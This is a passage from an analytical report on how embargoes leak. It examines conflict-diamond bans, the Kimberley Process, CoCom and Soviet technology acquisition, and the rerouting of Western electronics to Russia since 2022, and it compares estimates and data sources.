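| Côte d'Ivoire | 1994–99 | about 450,000 carats exported | 6 million carats |
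| Guinea | 1993–99 | 2.7 million carats exported | 4.8 million carats |
| The Gambia | 1998–99 | no mines | 655,000 carats |

Belgium recorded about 45 times as many Liberian diamonds as Liberia could have mined. They can't all have been rebel stones from Sierra Leone, because that country never produced more than 2 million carats a year, even at its 1960s peak, and the Belgian figure averages almost 7 million. The panel looked in Monrovia for the firms that had supposedly sold the diamonds and found neither the firms nor their listed addresses. Courier companies had been forwarding the firms' post to the company that ran Liberia's shipping registry. Most of the stones had probably never been in Liberia, and dealers had declared them Liberian to evade tax, launder money or break contracts.

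The rebel share of this trade was much smaller. Belgium recorded $247 million of diamonds as Liberian in 1999. Even if every RUF diamond had been labelled Liberian, RUF diamonds would have made up 28% of that total by De Beers' estimate of $70 million, and 10% to 51% across the full range of estimates. The false labels still helped the rebels, because a Liberian official moving RUF diamonds could hide them within a much larger fraud by other people.

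In July 2000 the Security Council banned all rough diamonds from Sierra Leone, and in October it exempted those with a new government certificate. The panel thought the ban had backfired and had "punished the victim and rewarded its enemies". Official exports had been only 9,320 carats in 1999, but bad publicity then scared some dealers into trading legally, and they exported 26,300 carats in the first half of 2000. The ban closed the legal route, so these dealers went back to smuggling. The RUF had hardly used the legal route, and the neighbouring countries its diamonds passed through were not under any ban.

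The panel recommended a ban on all Liberian diamonds, and the Council imposed one in 2001. Liberia's official exports were worth under $1 million a year, so the ban cost honest traders little. Dealers could no longer label banned stones as Liberian, but they could look for another country to name. In GAO's figures, diamond exports from the Gambia fell from $129 million in 1996 to $18 million in 2000, while those from the United Arab Emirates rose from $4 million to $177 million. Neither country has diamond mines. The stones were probably different, since the diamonds that Belgium bought from the Emirates in 1999 averaged under $3 a carat, far too cheap for Sierra Leonean gems. But the Emirates' rise shows how quickly a country without mines could become a large exporter.

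### What a Kimberley certificate proves

African diamond producers met in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000 to agree on a common response. Their talks led to the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme that began in 2003 and was similar to Sierra Leone's new system. The exporting government checks a parcel of rough diamonds, seals it and issues a numbered certificate. The importing government checks the seal and the certificate and turns away parcels without them. Members may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, so a country that stays out, or that the others suspend, loses most of its legal market.

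A certificate is good evidence of what happened to a parcel after an official sealed it, but much weaker evidence of where the stones came from. The panel on Sierra Leone called that country's certificates foolproof once diamonds were in the official system, but added that this was irrelevant to the RUF. GAO made a similar criticism of the Kimberley design in 2002. Controls between the mine and the first export were only "recommended", and the industry would police itself after import. A parcel of mixed stones did not need to name a country of origin. The US State Department replied that GAO had undervalued the political achievement, and that improvements would have to wait until the scheme had started.

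This weakness lets smugglers launder banned stones by mixing them with legal ones. A dealer can take a banned Central African stone to Cameroon and sell it to someone who says that a Cameroonian miner found it. If the official there believes this, the stone gets a genuine certificate. Such claims are hard to check because so much African diamond mining is done by people with shovels. *Illicit diamond flows from the Central African Republic* (Verbruggen, 2021) reports that the country had about 25,000 diamond-digging sites. Worldwide, a few industrial companies mine about 70% of diamonds and are fairly easy to inspect. Small-scale miners produce about 15%, largely in countries with little money for inspectors.

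The definition of a conflict diamond also limits the scheme. It covers only rough stones that rebels or their allies use to finance a war against a legitimate government, so it leaves out cut diamonds and abuses by governments. It also made the scheme slow to act. The International Crisis Group reported in 2010 that armed groups were operating in the Central African Republic's diamond areas, but the Kimberley Process considered suspending the country only after the Seleka rebel coalition had overthrown its government, according to BICC, a German peace research institute.

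Certificates make large frauds easier to detect. Members report how much they mine, export and import, and the panel on Sierra Leone thought a global scheme would have made anything like Belgium's 33.6 million "Liberian" carats impossible. The same reports show researchers when a country's legal exports collapse, but not where the missing stones went.

### The Central African Republic: one flow and several rates

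The Kimberley Process suspended the Central African Republic in May 2013. Smuggling was already common. The World Bank had estimated it at 25% to 40% in 2008, and Verbruggen uses 20% for the years before the ban. In those years the country legally exported 350,000 to 420,000 carats a year and probably mined 400,000 to 500,000.

A UN panel estimated in late 2014 that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, in the roughly 17 months since the suspension, or about 100,000 carats a year. Later, widely used figures imply a much larger flow. The US Geological Survey used satellite images to estimate output in 2017 at 330,000 carats. Legal exports, which had resumed from a few approved zones, came to only 11,526 carats in 2018, according to a study summarised by LandLinks, a website of the US aid agency USAID. If the difference was all smuggled, about 318,000 carats left illegally.

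| Period | Smuggled per year | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | roughly 90,000 carats | annual output of about 450,000 | 20% |
| May 2013 to late 2014 | roughly 100,000 carats | the same pre-war output | about 22% |
| May 2013 to late 2014 | roughly 100,000 carats | all exports, with legal ones banned | 100% |
| 2018 | roughly 318,000 carats | estimated output of 330,000 in 2017 | 97% |

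The 22% and 97% figures differ partly because the first is wartime smuggling as a share of peacetime output, while the second is smuggling as a share of what miners were thought to be digging at about the same time. As a share of all diamonds leaving the country, smuggling in 2013 and 2014 would be 100%, because legal exports were banned.

The quantities also differ threefold. Output was probably lower during the worst of the fighting than in 2017, which would have left less to smuggle. The methods also tend to err in opposite directions. The 2018 figure is a remainder, so it counts stones kept at home and mistakes in reading the satellite images as smuggling, while the 2014 figure may have missed much of the trade.

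The 97% smuggling rate is quite robust. Other estimates of output range from 187,000 to 451,000 carats, and with 2018's legal exports they give rates of 94% to 97%. The smuggled quantity is much less certain, ranging from 175,000 to 440,000 carats. Verbruggen calculated that smuggling fell from about 329,000 carats a year in 2016–18 to 165,000 in 2019–20, but much of that fall may come from a change in sources. The output figure for the earlier period is exactly the midpoint of one study's range, while the later one is close to the result of a field survey that covered only the west of the country and extrapolated to the rest.

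The smuggled share of diamonds leaving the country rose almost fivefold, from 20% to 97%, but the quantity smuggled rose only about three and a half times because the total fell by more than a quarter. Most of the extra smuggled stones were ones that dealers would have exported legally before the ban.

Many of the smuggled diamonds did not come from rebel areas. The zones that the Kimberley Process had approved for export produced about 164,000 carats in 2017, half of the national total. Legal exports in 2018 were only 7% of those zones' 2017 output, so about 150,000 carats a year were being smuggled out of them. LandLinks attributes this partly to the approval procedure. Monitors abroad had to check each month's parcels before export, which tied up the money of buying companies that had thin margins and needed to sell quickly. Large buyers left, and legal buyers declared only part of what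 they bought. Before the crisis, officers at the capital's airport had caught some smugglers, partly because they received a share of what they seized. By the time of the study, no smuggler had faced any consequences for years.

### Whether the embargo hurt the wrong people

*Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, by the Belgian research institute IPIS, draws on interviews with miners, traders and officials and concludes that the embargo often harmed small-scale miners more than armed groups. Before the crisis, 200 to 250 licensed collectors lent miners the money to dig and sold the miners' stones to a handful of buying houses in the capital. Much of that credit disappeared when the legal market closed. Legal exports had been worth $50 million to $60 million a year, but they never passed $8 million after they resumed.

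Armed groups did not need certificates or legal credit. Diamonds from areas they controlled reached the capital on domestic flights and then went abroad with other smuggled stones. From 2016, miners increasingly moved to gold, which was not embargoed and which they could mine without outside financing. Gold became a significant source of money for armed groups, so even a diamond ban with no leakage would have left them another mineral to tax or steal.

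A defender of the embargo can reply that other factors caused some of the harm attributed to it. Diamond prices were falling from 2016, violence in the west had driven many Muslim buyers into Cameroon, and the state had been weak long before 2013. Miners had also become reluctant to accept their financiers' prices because they knew what smugglers were paying, which suggests that the embargo had not forced them to sell at a steep discount. Without the ban, rebels could have sold to the large buying houses and received certificates for their stones.

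The point about smugglers' prices is fair, but it weakens the defence of the embargo as much as it supports it. If smugglers paid well, the embargo was not reducing what armed groups earned per stone, which is the main purpose of a ban on buying. The defence is strongest for 2013 to 2015, when a rebel coalition had just taken the country and legal exports would have given it a ready income. It is much weaker for later years, when nearly all stones were smuggled out even from the approved zones. Nobody can say with much confidence what armed groups would have earned without the ban.

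The Kimberley Process eased the embargo in stages from 2015 to 2019. Progress then stalled, partly because of the growing role of Russia's Wagner mercenaries. In November 2024 the Kimberley Process lifted the remaining restrictions, citing improved conditions. IPIS attributes the decision largely to political pressure and found no clear plan for dealing with the corruption and insecurity that had kept smuggling going.

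### The G7 ban on Russian diamonds

Russia mines more diamonds by weight than any other country. Its government sells them, so they are not conflict diamonds under the Kimberley definition and can travel with valid certificates. In December 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a separate ban to reduce Russia's income during its war in Ukraine. It applied to direct imports from January 2024, and from March it also covered Russian stones of one carat or more that had been cut in other countries. In September 2024 that minimum fell to half a carat.

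Most of the world's diamonds go to India for cutting, where Russian stones can be cut in the same workshops as African ones. An importer in New York or Antwerp cannot tell them apart afterwards, so enforcing the ban requires records that trace each stone back to its mine. The EU planned to make such tracing compulsory from March 2025 but postponed it. Until tracing is compulsory, the ban depends largely on suppliers' declarations of origin.

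## CoCom: Soviet buying through front companies and spies

Unlike the diamond bans, CoCom's controls targeted a buyer, the Soviet Union, which had two large spy services and a written list of what it wanted. Part of its paperwork reached the West in 1981, including its own count of how often it got what it asked for. The diamond cases lack this kind of evidence.

### How CoCom set its lists and granted exceptions

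CoCom's delegates started work in Paris in January 1950, with no treaty binding its members. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" with a secretariat of about a dozen people and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. Each member wrote its own export law and policed its own firms, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored a decision.

American aid at first helped enforce the arrangement. In 1949 the United States sent Western Europe about $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe, according to OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study for the US Congress. In 1951 Congress passed a law threatening to end aid to any country that sold strategic goods to the communist bloc, but the United States never carried out the threat. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe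 was worth more than the aid.

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, for nuclear materials and reactors, and for dual-use industrial goods such as computers and jet engines. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list. That list banned some goods outright, allowed others in limited quantities, and allowed the rest if the seller's government monitored how the buyer used them. The number of embargoed items grew from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 170 in 1954 and stood at 149 in 1976.

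Members reviewed the lists every few years and had to agree unanimously on any change. That made sense for adding an item, since every member would have to enforce the ban. It worked less well for removals, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. A single objection could keep an item on the list after other governments had stopped believing the ban was justified, and those governments might then barely enforce it.

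A firm that wanted to sell a banned item could ask its government to request an exception. Delegates met weekly on these requests and were supposed to answer within 18 days, and approval again had to be unanimous. In 1977, by OTA's count, they handled 1,087 requests, approved 836 and refused 31. Governments withdrew 44 more, and 176 were still pending. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 refusals and had itself submitted 419 of the requests. The approved sales, mostly of computers, came to $214 million, up from $11 million ten years earlier. These sales were legal and so were not leakage, and a Western computer from 1977 found in a Soviet laboratory may have arrived with CoCom's permission. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other members to allow no more exceptions for the Soviet Union.

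Some CoCom members exported controlled goods without asking the committee for approval. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American machine-tool maker, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. Washington refused, then relented because similar presses were available from France. According to Wrubel, France had already exported such presses to the Soviet Union without asking CoCom. Because France never admitted this, CoCom turned down the American request.

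A National Academies panel found CoCom weakest at controlling exports to other Western and neutral countries, from which goods could be re-exported to the Soviet bloc. Few members investigated foreign customers before or after a sale, and few kept a formal blacklist of known diverters. But the panel judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" at controlling direct trade with the bloc.

### The Military Industrial Commission's shopping list

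In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave Western intelligence detailed information on how the Soviet Union chose, paid for and obtained Western technology. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense published much of it in a 1985 white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, which described two separate Soviet programmes.

The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated all Soviet weapons development, ran one of them. Designers in 12 industries told the commission which Western equipment and documents they wanted, and it compiled their requests into a list. A typical entry named the item, the spending limit, and the agency that should obtain it, such as the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU) or the Ministry of Foreign Trade. One entry was for a memory-chip tester made by the American company Fairchild. The Soviet Union got the tester, and engineers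 copied its design concepts, which saved them several hundred man-years.

The commission mostly wanted single items to study and copy, and it sometimes valued documents as highly as hardware. It approved more than 50,000 rubles, about $140,000, for documents on the control system of the American space shuttle. Its annual fund was about half a billion rubles, or $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. Between 1976 and 1980, its collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of hardware and over 400,000 documents. Soviet engineers used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents to improve military equipment.

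Papers on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet designers about five years by their own estimate, along with research that would have cost $55 million. Soviet ministries credited the programme with saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980. That is well below the 2.5 billion rubles that a fund of half a billion a year would have provided, but the agencies may not have spent it all, and the savings exclude capital costs. The Soviets probably gained more in time and better weapons than in money.

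### How often the Soviet agencies succeeded

The rates below all come from Soviet records, by way of the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the 1987 National Academies panel.

| Result | Denominator | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About a third met, in full or in part | The requests on the list that year (more than 3,500) | Each year in the early 1980s |
| About 50% met in full (more than 3,500 requests) | All requests in the five-year plan | 1976–80 |
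| About 70% under some Western control | Acquisitions that Soviet officials judged most significant | 1976 to the early 1980s |

One year's list in the early 1980s had roughly 3,500 entries, and coincidentally the agencies also met 3,500 requests over five years in the late 1970s.

The yearly rate is lower than the five-year rate because an unmet request could stay on the list and succeed later. For example, the list might always hold 3,500 requests, with the agencies meeting a third of them each year and designers replacing those with new ones. Over five years the designers would ask for about 8,170 different things, made up of the original 3,500 and about 1,170 new ones in each of the next four years. The agencies would get about 5,830 of them, or 71%. If the designers instead replaced the whole list every year, the five-year rate would also be a third. The reported 50% lies between these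 two figures because the commission carried over some old requests and issued many new ones. The yearly and five-year rates can't be reconciled exactly, since the yearly one includes requests met only in part and they cover different years.

The yearly rate is the better guide to delay, since a one-in-three chance each year would mean an average wait of three years. The five-year rate is the better guide to denial. It implies that half of what the designers wanted in the late 1970s had not fully arrived by the end of the plan. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took the one-third rate as strong evidence that Western security and export controls were having an effect. That seems fair, but requests were also growing by about 15% a year, so the designers evidently thought they were worth making.

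The commission's list is a fairly good stand-in for what the Soviets would have bought without the embargo, because it records what they wanted. It is a flawed denominator for the leakage rate, though, because it counts a request for one manual the same as a request for a chip tester, and it includes military secrets that no Western firm could have sold.

The 70% figure is the share of Soviet acquisitions that were under Western controls, not the share of controlled Western technology that escaped. The 1987 National Academies panel applied it to everything that the Soviet Union acquired in the West. The white paper used a figure of about this size only for the most significant acquisitions, and it counted classified papers as well as export-controlled goods. The share was much lower among the 100,000 documents that arrived each year. About 10% were classified, and 10% to 20% of the rest were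 under some company or government restriction, so only 19% to 28% were restricted in any way.

Officials produced all these numbers for their superiors, and the 1987 panel warned that they might have inflated their successes. The commission's annual report is partly protected against this because it drew on evaluations by the ministries that had wanted the items, not on claims by the spies who obtained them. But the ministries' managers also tended to exaggerate, at least about how much money they had saved.

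### Stolen secrets and traded goods

Between 1978 and 1981 William Bell, a radar specialist at the American firm Hughes Aircraft, worked for Polish intelligence. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that his spying advanced Soviet technology by about five years. Stricter CoCom lists could not have stopped him, because they worked through export licences and he passed on information without seeking one.

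The published figures show which agency met the requests, but not how many the Soviet Union met through trade. Soviet and East European intelligence services met 60% to 70% of those fully satisfied in 1976–80, and about 90% of the most significant ones. But intelligence officers also bought goods through intermediaries, and much of what they collected was public. About 90% of the documents were unclassified, including NASA reports and papers from scientific conferences. The GRU might therefore have met a request through theft, smuggling or public sources.

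The success rates of a third and a half are therefore upper limits on the share of requests that Soviet agencies met by evading export controls. The 1987 National Academies panel wanted intelligence agencies to sort losses by channel more carefully. Senior Western intelligence officials told the panel that espionage contributed most to Soviet military power, followed by diversion and then by purchases of uncontrolled technology.

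The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) found that by 1990 diversion and legal sales in countries outside CoCom had come to account for most successful acquisitions, because so much of the modern equipment the Soviet Union needed was dual-use. Moscow had also lost much of the help it used to get from the Polish, Hungarian and Czechoslovak secret services.

### Production equipment in bulk

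The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran a separate programme to buy production equipment in quantity and put it straight into factories. In one year in the early 1970s, Soviet buyers illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces for treating silicon wafers, ten machines for aligning the patterns on them, and three chip testers. By the early 1980s they had more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They also obtained finished chips through trading companies in various countries, perhaps as many as 100 million a year.

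Neither number can be turned into a leakage rate. The 2,500 pieces include equipment that Western governments did not control, and the white paper did not give the number that were controlled. The 100 million chips are a rough maximum. The white paper also had no estimate of what Soviet factories made for themselves or would have bought without CoCom, so there is no total to compare either number with.

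A new control could turn legal trade into leakage. Before 1980 the Soviet Union openly bought hundreds of tons of the purified silicon that chipmakers use. Western governments then restricted it, and Soviet buyers kept getting it through diversion. The restriction may still have cut the quantity considerably, but no tonnage is available for the later years.

Soviet officials often hired Western traders to do the smuggling for a fee or a commission. They usually agreed the contract in Moscow, out of sight of Western police. The trader then set up the false buyers, placed the orders and arranged the shipping, and sometimes he installed and serviced the machines. The Soviet side paid by letter of credit, at prices that the Office of the Secretary of Defense called "lucrative, but not outrageous". If the police caught anyone, it was a Western businessman. American officials had identified more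 than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions, and they assumed they had missed many more.

The best-known of these traders was Richard Mueller, a West German whose dealings with the Soviet bloc went back to the early 1970s. At one time he had more than 75 firms in six Western countries. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven VAX computers, made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation, which Soviet engineers could have used to design chips. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought the machines in the United States, and the shipment moved through Europe. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of it, but the National Academies panel reported that some of the equipment reached the Soviet Union.

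The seizure made Mueller famous, but he had already been in the business for about ten years, and he was still at large in 1987. An estimate of Soviet diversion based on the cases known in 1982 would have missed most of his trade. Estimates based on detected cases generally have this problem.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quieter propellers

One of the most damaging cases began with spying and involved no front company or third country. By 1980 a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, had told Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Soviet officials then looked for machines that could mill smoother blades. Early in 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation. Toshiba Machine agreed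 to supply the milling machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, the computers that guided them.

The parties signed their contracts in 1981. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* puts the price of the four milling machines at $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. The machines cost less than $20 a kilogram and were far too large for a courier to carry, but false paperwork got them through. A CoCom-controlled machine of this type could move its cutting tool and workpiece along nine axes at once, which allowed it to cut complex curves. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a simpler two-axis model to a civilian electricity project in Leningrad, and nobody at the ministry questioned the application.

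Accounts that go by the contracts date the case to 1981, while those that go by the deliveries date it to 1983 or 1984. Two machines were running at a Leningrad shipyard by December 1983, and the others followed. Toshiba Machine also exported four smaller five-axis machines in 1984.

Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to install the equipment, yet Western intelligence apparently noticed nothing until 1985. According to Wrubel, Japanese officials believed that the Moscow manager of Wako Koeki had demanded money for his silence and wrote to CoCom when he wasn't paid. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. The case became public in April 1987. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, and the Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned.

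Because the manufacturer itself was lying, the licensing system had no way to find out what was in the crates.

A Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years. He thought the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on submarine detection over the next 15 to 20 years to make up for it, at least 1,400 times the price of the four machines. By another estimate, the cost could exceed $10 billion. These figures deserve some suspicion, because Japan disputed the American view of the damage and Soviet designers had also made their submarines quieter by other means. American officials also first thought that the nine-axis machines had made the submarine propellers, then concluded that the five-axis machines had done so and that the larger ones were for aircraft carriers.

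### Keystone equipment and the trouble with copying chips

The Toshiba machines were keystone equipment, whichever propellers they made. A Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy introduced that term in 1976 for machines that make other products. The share of units that get through is a poor measure of leakage for such goods. If eight machines were enough to re-equip a fleet, a control that stopped 90% of Soviet orders for milling machines but let those eight through would still have failed.

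The harm can also come through legal trade. In the 1970s the Soviet Union openly bought grinding machines from an American firm to make small precision bearings, which missiles need for guidance. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a few of the machines were enough to supply Soviet missile designers with all the high-quality bearings they needed. The CIA thought Soviet industry would have learned to make such bearings eventually, so the purchase mainly saved time. A leakage rate would not include this sale, because it was legal.

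Keystone equipment still depends on the factory around it. A Japanese firm built the Soviet Union a complete plant in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an older type of computer memory that appeals to weapon designers because it resists radiation. The firm handed the plant over in December 1976, with enough documentation for Soviet engineers to build duplicates. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) puts the plant's rated output at 120 million bits of memory a year. In its first 18 months the plant made fewer than eight million, under 5% of capacity. The equipment worked, but the Soviet metals used in it were poor.

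Chips were a harder problem than bearings, but Soviet engineers copied them successfully for a while. The Office of the Secretary of Defense traced most Soviet integrated circuits to Western originals, and the Soviet version of Intel's 8080A processor had a similar part number. Copies of a family of Texas Instruments chips had been in Soviet missiles and other weapons since the mid-1970s. Copying was a reasonable way to supply a military that needed a modest number of reliable, fairly simple chips.

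Copying chips was a bad way to catch up, since a copier can only start once the original is on sale. The CIA found that Soviet copies of American processors came four to seven years after the originals. Each generation was also harder to copy. By the mid-1980s an engineer had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they worked together, and then master the processing steps that had produced them. The finished chip reveals little about those steps. The 1987 National Academies panel pointed out that American firms needed considerable time to reproduce a product in their own foreign factories, even with all the equipment and every detail of the process.

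Low output made the problem worse. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that the Soviet Union made 100 to 1,000 times fewer, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. Making chips in enormous numbers is how chipmakers learn which steps are ruining them. Soviet factories made too few to learn quickly, so their output stayed low.

### Whether the gap closed

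American assessments disagreed about how much the Soviet Union gained from all this.

| Source | Field | Soviet lag | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 years | Down from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s |
| CIA, 1985 | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years | Likely to widen |
| National Academies, 1987 | Most dual-use technology, on average | About 5 to 10 years | Not closing |
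| National Academies, 1991 | Most key technologies, on average | At least 5 to 10 years | Not closing |

The estimates of the lag are fairly compatible. The National Academies figures are averages over many fields, while the white paper's covers microelectronics alone. The estimates also depend on what they measure. The CIA mostly measured the time between the first deliveries of an American product and those of its Soviet equivalent, and it thought the American lead in computers would be at least several years longer if it accounted for production volume and quality. A country that has just made its first good chip may be five years behind by the CIA's usual measure and ten years behind in supplying its factories with such chips.

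The trends are harder to reconcile, but the estimates do not cover quite the same years. The white paper looked back to the mid-1970s, when Soviet chip factories had little Western equipment, and credited that equipment with most of their later progress. The National Academies panels judged the 1980s. It is quite possible that Western machines greatly improved Soviet chipmaking in the 1970s and that the West then advanced at least as fast as the Soviet Union could follow. The white paper itself predicted that the microelectronics gap would widen as chips became harder to copy.

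The 1991 panel also cited a Defense Department scorecard that showed the United States leading the Soviet Union in 15 of 20 military technologies in 1990, up from 13 in 1986. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks because the two scorecards used slightly different categories. The later one dropped nuclear warheads, where the two countries had been level, and split materials into aerospace materials, where the United States led, and armour, where the Soviet Union led. The United States led in microelectronics and computers in both years, so the change in the total has no bearing on the dispute about chips.

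The CIA, like the 1987 panel, blamed much of the lag on the Soviet system, so the persistent gap does not prove that CoCom worked. The Yerevan plant missed its target even though the Soviet Union had obtained the whole factory and its manuals. But if the white paper was right that Western machines accounted for most of the progress in Soviet chipmaking, Soviet industry could make good use of at least some equipment, and each machine that CoCom stopped probably held it back to some degree.

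## Russia since 2022: rerouting Western electronics through third countries

Russia's arms industry today mostly wants parts that any electronics wholesaler stocks, whereas the Soviet Union used spies and smugglers to get Western machines that few factories made. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, point out that most microchips need an export licence only for a few destinations, such as Russia, North Korea, China and Iran. A chip can therefore travel most of the way to a Russian missile factory without a licence.

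### Fifty customs codes

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan share the common high priority list of 50 customs codes, the standard numbers that traders use to declare goods. They sort the codes into tiers by how much Russian weapons depend on the goods and how easily Russia could find them elsewhere.

| Tier | Goods | Why the coalition placed them there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits: processors, memories, amplifiers and others | Precision-guided weapons need them, Russia lacks its own production, and few companies make them |
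| 2 | Wireless and satellite navigation parts, passive components | Russia may make some but prefers coalition products |
| 3.A | Discrete electronic components, navigation equipment, digital cameras | Russian weapons contain them, but more countries sell them |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components | Russian weapons contain them |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Factories need it to make the parts above |
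| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Factories need them for precision work |

The customs codes are so broad that the one for processors covers everything from a controller worth a dollar or two to a powerful computer chip, whoever made it. Statistics on Russia's imports of listed goods therefore include Chinese chips, most of which the coalition doesn't control, along with the American chips it does. Only the controlled chips count as leakage. Much of Tier 4 is keystone equipment, so a few units of it can matter more than a large shipment of Tier 1 goods.

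### From the chip factory to the Russian importer

A maker of cheap commodity chips sells them by the thousand to a distributor, often straight from a factory in Asia. The distributor sells to smaller resellers, and one of those sells to a trading company in Hong Kong or mainland China. That company ships the chips to a trading company in Russia, which supplies an arms factory. The maker may know only the distributor, and the distributor only the next reseller. The chips may be resold several times before a customs form lists Russia as their destination.

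Hong Kong is the most important transit point for chips because it already re-exports so many of them. Its government enforces only UN sanctions, and the UN has imposed none on Russia over the war, so a Hong Kong trader breaks no local law by selling American chips to Russia. *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), a study by the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, found that 38% of the supplier companies it examined had started after the invasion. People from Russia or other former Soviet states had founded more than 20% of them.

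The individual shipments are small. StateWatch counted more than 7,600 shipments of products from the Swiss chipmaker STMicroelectronics through Hong Kong to Russia between March 2022 and February 2024. Together they were worth $80.2 million, an average of about $10,500 each. Most of the products came from the company's factories in Malaysia, China and Morocco, and may never have been in Europe.

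NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption commission, traced another seller, a Shenzhen company that presents itself as a maker of "smart" sex toys. One of its consignments contained 10,000 integrated circuits and cost $17,214, or $1.72 a chip. An order of that size would attract little attention in the legal electronics trade. Over about two years, the company sent at least 30 consignments to the same Russian importer, for roughly $426,000 in all.

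When the United States sanctions one of these trading companies, another tends to replace it. Kossek and Stewart report that new Russian importers also appear soon after old ones are sanctioned. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* found only two Russian importers that stopped importing restricted goods after American sanctions. Six others had bought more than $65 million of Tier 1 goods by the end of 2023, before the United States sanctioned them in 2024.

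Coalition countries legitimately sell so many listed goods to Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates that analysts looking at coalition exports cannot easily spot the extra goods that go on to Russia. Risinger and Hilgenstock note that Russia took an almost negligible share of the coalition's exports of these goods even before the war.

Russian customs forms record both the country that shipped a good and the country where it was made. Egorov and colleagues used these forms to separate rerouting, in which Russia buys the same product through a middleman, from substitution, in which it buys a local equivalent. Imports of sanctioned products from countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150% after the invasion. Almost all of the increase was rerouting, and about two-thirds of it consisted of goods made in the countries that had banned their sale. Substitution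 was much smaller, at least until the end of 2023. Kossek and Stewart found a similar pattern for chips. Russia bought more Chinese brands than before, but these still made up less than 10% of its Tier 1 imports.

### Western chips in the wreckage

In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reported that 27 Russian weapons and other military systems contained 450 different foreign parts. The KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, examined nearly 2,800 foreign parts for a 2024 report. Companies from coalition countries made about 95% of them, and American companies alone made 72%. *Russia's Overnight Attack on Ukraine Used 35,000 Foreign-Made Components, Sanctions Official Says* (Zavadska, 2026) gives a newer count, for a single night in July 2026.

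This is good evidence that Russian weapon designers depend on American chips and have not managed to replace them. But the number of parts per weapon reflects the weapon's design, so it doesn't measure how many chips get past the embargo.

The 95% figure is a share of only those weapons parts that investigators could trace to a maker. It leaves out unmarked parts, which could be Chinese, so it doesn't show that nearly everything Russia imports for its arms industry is Western. By one estimate, which FREE Network summarises, companies based in sanctioning countries accounted for only 40% of the high-priority goods that Russia imported in 2023. That figure is a share of spending on the whole list, including power supplies, cameras and machine tools, many of which go to civilian buyers.

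Some of the parts that investigators found in 2022 must have come from stock Russia had bought legally. Emlinger and Lefebvre, two economists at the French research centre CEPII, found that Russia's imports of the targeted goods jumped just before the invasion. In Kossek and Stewart's data, Tier 1 imports reached more than $160 million in December 2021, up from a normal $80 million to $100 million a month. The extra $60 million to $80 million would have covered only a month or two of the shortfall that other countries' export statistics show after the invasion. Russia may have bought extra chips in other months too, or held older reserves, but the December purchases can't explain Western chips in weapons built years later.

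### Why the import figures disagree

The KSE Institute has published three quite different estimates of how much Russia still imports. Its 2024 report found that imports of battlefield goods had recovered to about 10% below the pre-sanctions level in 2023, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The institute's April 2026 tracker found that imports of listed goods had fallen by more than half in value, with China supplying about 75% of the total. In October 2026, KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* reported that Russia may have imported at least as much in 2023 as before the war, and that imports fell in 2024.

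Most of the disagreement comes from the researchers using different records. The 2024 report used Russian customs records of individual transactions. The April tracker used other countries' reported exports to Russia, because the available Russian records were incomplete after 2023, and warned that this would undercount the trade. The October edition combined both sources.

Kossek and Stewart had already found opposite trends in the two kinds of record for the same goods. In the exporters' statistics, Russia's Tier 1 imports in 2022 and 2023 were between a third and a half of their level before the invasion. In the Russian records, they rose from the usual $50–150 million a month to about $200 million a month in the first half of 2023, with peaks near $300 million.

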